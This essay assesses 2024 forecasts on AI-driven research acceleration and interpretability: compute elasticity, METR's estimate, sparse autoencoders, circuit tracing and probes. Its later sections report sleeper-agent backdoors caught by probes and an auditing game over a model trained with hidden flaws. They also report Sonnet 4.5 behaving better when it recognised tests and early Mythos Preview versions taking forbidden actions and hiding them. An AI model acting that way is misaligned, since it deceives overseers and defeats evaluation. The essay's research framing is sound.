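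The standard test of computer use is OSWorld, which has 369 tasks in real desktop programs. People complete about 72% of them, and the best model completed 12% in spring 2024. Anthropic reported 42% for Claude Sonnet 4, released the same day as the May 2025 episode, and 61% for Sonnet 4.5 that September. It reported 73% for Opus 4.6 in February 2026, which put the model at about the human rate roughly nine months after the episode.

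OSWorld makes computer use look somewhat easier than it is. Epoch AI examined the tasks in 2025 and found that an agent could do about 15% of them by typing commands alone, and could replace much of the clicking with short programs in another 30%. A model that codes well can therefore score well without being equally good at using a mouse.

### Do compute and judgement limit research?

Douglas thought in 2024 that compute and "taste", or judgement about which ideas to pursue, held Gemini back more than engineering did (00:48:27). He argued that if engineering were the limit, Google could have sped up Gemini by moving thousands of its programmers onto it. Bricken disagreed when it came to interpretability, where his team badly wanted more engineers.

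Douglas guessed that ten times the compute would make research five times faster, and Patel called this an elasticity of 0.5. If speed grows as compute to the power *e*, where *e* is the elasticity, then 10^*e* = 5 gives *e* ≈ 0.7. With an elasticity of 0.5, ten times the compute would make research only 3.2 times faster.

The exponent affects how much automated engineering can achieve. Suppose progress depends on compute and labour, with exponents that add up to one. If compute has an exponent of 0.7, labour has an exponent of 0.3. Doubling the pace through labour alone would then require researchers to work ten times as fast. With Patel's figure, they would need to work only four times as fast.

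METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best available evidence on what happened. METR staff spent eleven weeks with internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) explains that the public evidence for this comes from an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on this index have grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

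That estimate is fragile. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and drops to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models, according to Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company's public report in August had said AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. According to Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, METR calculated 1.97 from one of the main indicators in the private version of the report, which makes the public wording look rather generous to the company.

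If METR is roughly right, faster engineers also led to faster progress, the last step in Douglas's 2024 forecast. METR attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but thinks other causes mattered more in late 2025. AI therefore probably didn't speed up research much until around his deadline or later. Even that was sooner than some specialists expected. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, recalls that Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026.

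Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimated how much faster researchers would have to work to double overall AI progress. Larger training runs also improve models, so doubling progress through better methods alone means finding those methods two to three times as fast. She gave labour and experiment compute equal weight, so she squared that number to get a labour speed-up of four to nine times, then raised it to about ten because good ideas get harder to find as researchers use them up. Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times. With Douglas's exponent, the range before the adjustment for harder-to-find ideas would be 10 to nearly 40 times, so either compute matters less than he guessed or something besides labour grew.

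METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but labs also use compute to test ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that this research compute did grow. If AI makes researchers several times more productive, a sensible company gives them several times more compute for experiments. In a model by Greenblatt, labour has an exponent of 0.55 and research compute 0.45. If both grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the gain, which cuts METR's 80% to 44%.

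His argument assumes that Anthropic could increase its research compute that quickly, even though chips are scarce and customers compete for them. The dispute is also partly about whether to credit AI or the extra compute, because the compute was worth buying only once AI had made researchers more productive. Either way, agents and chips both contributed, much as Douglas had described when he called more compute a necessary part of faster progress.

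OpenAI's November survey also allows an estimate of the exponent. The median researcher would give up 30% of the team's compute, or 40% of its headcount, to keep the best coding agents. If those two losses are equally harmful and the exponents add up to one, compute has an exponent of about 0.59. This is a rough estimate from a hypothetical question, but it falls between the others.

| Basis | Exponent on compute | Research speed with 10 times the compute | Labour speed-up needed to double that speed |
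|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's model | 0.45 | 2.8 times | 3.5 times |
| Patel's figure, and Cotra's assumption | 0.5 | 3.2 times | 4 times |
| OpenAI's survey | 0.59 | 3.9 times | 5.4 times |
| Douglas's guess | 0.7 | 5 times | 10 times |

The same answers imply that losing the agents would slow a team by only about 19%, which is hard to reconcile with a tenfold gain in labour. Researchers may have answered carelessly, or OpenAI's agents may help less than Anthropic's staff believe theirs do.

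Events at OpenAI also support Douglas's remark that labs always have more experiments than chips. In August 2026, security restrictions cut the compute for experiments on its Astra model by 59% in a week. Researchers moved other work onto the freed chips, making up about 85% of the drop. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), a machine-written article, quotes an Anthropic researcher who described being "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute".

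Judgement has been slower to automate than coding. OpenAI sorted its agents' output by type of work and found that high-level planning still made up very little of it in August 2026, even though every category had grown since January. Its researchers still choose priorities and decide which results to pursue, the part of the job that Douglas had called really hard.

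## Did interpretability advance as Bricken expected?

Bricken's predictions about interpretability all assumed that researchers could describe a model's internal activity, which makes little sense when examined one neuron at a time, as a list of recognisable concepts, or features. When Patel asked what would be happening if this were wrong, Bricken said he found it hard to think about because he thought so much in terms of features (02:09:30). He still named some results that would count against the assumption, and several teams have since produced relevant evidence.

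### From neurons to features

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, which every layer updates. One number can reflect several unrelated concepts. Bricken said, for example, that a single neuron might respond to Chinese text, fish, trees and the full stops in web addresses. Interpretability researchers explain this by *superposition*, the idea that a model has more concepts to represent than neurons, so it represents each concept as a direction in the space of all its neurons, and these directions overlap a little.

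A space of 1,000 dimensions has room for only 1,000 directions at right angles, but for vastly more that are nearly at right angles. Two random directions typically overlap by about 0.03, or 1/√1000. If 20 other concepts are active at full strength when the model reads off one concept, they add noise of about √20 × 0.03, or 0.14. With 500 active, the noise would be about 0.7, nearly drowning out the signal. Superposition therefore works only when few concepts are active at once, which is usually true of text.

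*Dictionary learning* tries to undo this compression. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that researchers train on the activity of a finished model. It turns the activity *x* into a much longer list of feature strengths *f*ᵢ, most of them zero, and then rebuilds *x* by adding up the matching directions *v*ᵢ:

*x̂* = *b* + Σ *f*ᵢ*v*ᵢ

Here *b* is a constant offset. Training minimises ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σ *f*ᵢ‖*v*ᵢ‖. The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises using many features at once. Researchers don't specify the concepts in advance, but label the features after training by reading the texts that activate them.

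Which features researchers find depends on how many they allow. In Bricken's example (02:39:20), expanding 1,000 neurons to 2,000 features might give only a coarse "biology" feature, while expanding them to a million might give one for "anthrax". He called this *feature splitting* and hoped it would save money, because researchers could look for finer features only where the biology feature was active instead of paying for a million features everywhere.

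*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), which Bricken co-authored, came out two months after the episode and applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. The team trained autoencoders with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the model's middle layer. The largest had a feature representing the production of biological weapons, which is close to the level of detail Bricken wanted. A "San Francisco" feature in the smallest autoencoder split into two features in the next and eleven in the largest.

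Related features mostly pointed in similar directions, as Bricken's search would require. But the two larger dictionaries had a group of earthquake features with no counterpart nearby in the smallest one. A search that started from the coarse features could miss concepts like these.

Coverage was a bigger problem. Sonnet could name every London borough, but the team found features for only about 60% of them. Templeton and colleagues estimated that a concept appearing once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary of about a billion working features. Their largest dictionary had about 12 million working features, because roughly 65% of its features never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens. Still, the group scaling up dictionary learning had quickly shown that the method worked on a commercial model.

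### Circuits took twice as long

Bricken gave the group looking for circuits about six months. Its main results came out on 27 March 2025, a day short of a year after the episode. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) described the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku with 30 million features.

The method replaces the parts of the model that process each token separately with a *cross-layer transcoder*. Its features read the model's activity at one layer and can contribute to the output of every later layer. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) explains that this reduces duplicates in the diagram, because a tool that handles each layer separately tends to find the same concept repeatedly.

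The researchers then choose a prompt and hold the model's attention patterns fixed. This makes the input to each feature a sum of contributions from earlier features, so they can draw a graph of which features influenced which. They prune the graph to about a tenth of its nodes, which reduces the behaviour it explains by about 20%. Because the graph describes a substitute for the model, they test it by changing the same features in the real model.

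For example, Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph showed "Dallas" features activating "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to produce the answer. When the researchers replaced the "Texas" features with "California" ones, Haiku answered "Sacramento". In another case, Haiku had to write a second line to rhyme with "grab it". Features for "rabbit" were active before it began the line, so it had planned the ending. The team found such planning features in about half the poems it examined.

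These results are impressive, but Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then they saw only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. In Ameisen and colleagues' tests on a smaller research model, the best substitute chose the same next token as the original model on 50% of prompts. They left out prompts where the original was very confident, so the figure would probably be higher on ordinary text.

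Publication dates lag behind research, so the tools may have worked before March 2025. But Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Haiku only in October 2024, after Bricken's six months had ended, and the work it had published by then was much more limited. The method in the May 2024 paper could identify middle-layer features that influenced an answer, but could not follow them from layer to layer. Bricken was right about the direction, but he allowed about half the time the work needed. Even in March 2025, the tools had a success rate of one in four, which may or may not count as "working well".

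### Attention was harder

The remaining group worked on attention heads. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues described its attempts in *Progress on Attention* (2025). The most ambitious was to train a wide replacement for a whole attention layer. This produced a few interpretable heads, but the team could not get the training to work well.

A simpler tool with 100,000 features gave good evidence that models spread one attention behaviour over several heads. When the researchers forced each feature to use a single head, they usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy. They still could not explain why a head attends to one token rather than another.

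That gap made some circuit diagrams useless. In a multiple-choice question, the first method could show that the model copied "B" from the list of options, but not why it chose B. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) offered a partial solution that July. An attention head scores each pair of tokens by multiplying a description of one by a description of the other. If both descriptions are sums of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features, and researchers can see which pairs matter. In the multiple-choice case, heads attended to a "correct answer" feature, and moving that feature to another option changed the model's answer.

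So work on attention took sixteen months to reach roughly the stage that the other circuit work had reached in twelve, and it is still unfinished. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, a paper at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, opens by stating that "we lack tools to understand why a model attends to a particular token."

### Simple probes did better than Bricken expected

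Patel asked in 2024 why Anthropic did not just use a *linear probe*, a simple classifier trained on a model's activity to detect one property, such as lying. Bricken replied that the best-known attempt, by Collin Burns, was not replicating well, and that "with linear probes, you need to know what you're looking for" (02:52:34). The replication problems were weak evidence against ordinary probes, which are trained on labelled examples, because Burns's method was designed to find truth without them.

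Less than a month later, Anthropic published *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*. The sleeper agents were models that Anthropic had trained to behave well until they saw a trigger, such as a sign that the year was 2024. The researchers asked a model whether it was doing something dangerous, recorded its activity for the answers "yes" and "no", and used the difference as a probe. The probe predicted when the model would misbehave with an AUROC above 99%, meaning that it scored a random harmful case higher than a random harmless one more than 99% of the time.

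A month later, Templeton and colleagues built probes in almost the same way, but they could not interpret any of the probe directions from the texts that activated them. In most cases they also could not use the directions to steer the model, even where dictionary features worked. The two results are compatible because a direction can be excellent for detecting something without being easy to label or useful for changing behaviour. Training the sleeper agents to misbehave on a trigger may also have left an unusually clear trace, making them easy to detect. Anthropic warned that deception that arose naturally might look different.

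Google DeepMind's interpretability team then compared the two methods on a practical problem, recognising harmful requests. It reported in March 2025 that ordinary probes were nearly perfect, even on jailbreak prompts unlike those in training. A single dictionary feature did much worse. A classifier that used about 20 features fit the training examples but generalised noticeably worse to the jailbreaks. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half of the gap. Even a probe trained on the autoencoder's reconstruction did worse than one trained on the original activity, so the reconstruction had lost useful information. The team decided to give research on these autoencoders a lower priority.

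DeepMind's experiment doesn't address Bricken's main objection, because the researchers knew they were looking for harmful requests and had labelled examples. Patel had already argued that dictionary features need labels too, so a wrong idea of deception would undermine either method. Bricken replied that his team could find many directions first and label them later. That helps much more when nobody knows what is wrong with a model than when somebody does.

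By May 2025, Bricken had broadened his view and wanted to use both probes and mechanistic interpretability. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, he compared probes to a polygraph and mechanistic interpretability to neurosurgery. That division of labour seems right to me, and events have favoured it. In January 2026, Anthropic and DeepMind both described probes for catching misuse of their production models. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* combines the two approaches by using circuit tracing to study where a probe's signal comes from.

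### The results that would have counted against features

Bricken named three findings that would make him doubt the feature view (02:12:59). One was that features only sort the data into clusters, without reflecting anything the model does with it. A feature for errors in code is good evidence against this. Templeton and colleagues found that it responded to bugs in Python, C and Scheme but not to a misspelling in ordinary English. When they amplified it, Sonnet produced an error message for correct code, and when they suppressed it, Sonnet predicted the output of faulty code as if the bug weren't there.

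The worry still applies to features that researchers judge only by their labels. In 2025, Heap and colleagues trained autoencoders on untrained language models with random weights, and the resulting features got interpretability scores similar to those of features from trained models. A plausible label therefore shows little unless researchers also test what the feature does.

Bricken also said it would be a problem if amplifying a feature didn't change the model's output to match the feature's label. The best-known case where it did is the Golden Gate Bridge feature. When Anthropic set the feature to ten times its normal maximum, Sonnet identified itself as the bridge. Anthropic briefly put a version online as Golden Gate Claude.

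That feature was hand-picked. AxBench, a 2025 comparison by Wu, Arora and colleagues, tested steering across many concepts in two Gemma models and scored the results from 0 to 2. Prompting averaged about 0.89, compared with 0.24 for adding a simple difference between average activations and 0.17 for dictionary features. Later that year, Arad and colleagues made steering with features two to three times more effective by choosing features that clearly affected the output. Many features evidently respond to a concept but are not good at making the model produce it, which is a milder form of the failure Bricken described.

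His last worry was that concepts might lie on continuous surfaces, or manifolds, rather than being separate items. This turned out to be true of some concepts. In 2024, Engels and colleagues found that several models arrange the days of the week in a circle. In October 2025, Anthropic's Gurnee and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku determines when to start a new line in text of fixed width. The model represents the character count as a position on a curve, and dictionary learning splits that curve into features that each cover a range of counts.

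The features in that case are real but give a clumsy description, like describing a road by listing the towns along it. This limits the feature view but doesn't refute it, because many other concepts still behave like separate items.

### Automated interpretability

With millions of features, people cannot do all the labelling and testing. Bricken's "real hope" in 2024 was that models would do this work (03:01:44). A year later, he had a concrete test of that hope. Another Anthropic team had trained a model to have a hidden flaw and challenged colleagues to find it. The model's training data included invented news reports claiming that AI systems share 52 bad habits, such as recommending chocolate in recipes, and the model had learned to behave that way.

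Three of the four teams found the flaw within the three days allowed, one of them in 90 minutes. The fourth could only talk to the model, while the successful teams could also examine its internals and training data. The exercise therefore shows that this access helps, but not how much interpretability contributed.

On the Dwarkesh Podcast in May 2025, Bricken said that a version of Claude with interpretability tools could also win the game from start to finish. In July, Anthropic reported that a single agent found the root cause in about 13% of attempts, and that combining the findings of many parallel attempts raised this to 42%. If attempts were independent, at least one of ten would succeed about 75% of the time, so part of the difficulty must be recognising the right answer among the wrong ones.

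Later evidence suggests that other tools helped the agents more than interpretability did. *AuditBench* (2026), by Sheshadri and colleagues, tested an auditing agent on 56 models with hidden behaviours. Interpretability tools, which look inside the model, sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that generated varied prompts and analysed the replies. Bricken was right that models could take over much of this work, though they were still unreliable at it in 2025.

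### Interpretability and the decision to release a model

Bricken hoped to find a deception circuit that would be active when a model decides to deceive someone, but not when it merely thinks about deception (02:54:04). Researchers have found pieces of this in two studies, though neither result is a general lie detector. When Templeton and colleagues amplified a feature for secrecy, Sonnet planned to lie to the user. They also warned that a model can represent the concept of lying without telling any lies. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues found that Haiku had worked backwards from an answer the user suggested, while its written working looked like an honest calculation.

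Anthropic has nevertheless begun to use these tools before releasing models. In September 2025, it found internal signs that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised artificial tests. Suppressing these signs made the model misbehave somewhat more often in some tests, so its good behaviour depended partly on recognising that it was being tested. The April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview came closer to what Bricken had wanted. In rare cases, early versions had taken forbidden actions and hidden what they had done, and features for concealment and avoiding suspicion were active as they did so.

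In these cases, interpretability helped explain behaviour that researchers had mostly noticed by other means. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release because of its hacking skills, not because of anything found in its features.

Bricken had placed "GPT-7" at ASL-4, a level in Anthropic's safety policy for models that would need stronger safeguards than those of 2024. In May 2025 he still described ASL-4 as a future stage. He said that by that stage interpretability researchers would ideally be close to proving how a model would behave, and at worst would use whatever tools they had, as in the auditing game. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy around regular risk reports and a public safety roadmap, and dropped its promise to pause unilaterally if it could not meet a higher level's requirements. Its release decisions since then have looked more like Bricken's worst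 case, with interpretability as one source of evidence among several.
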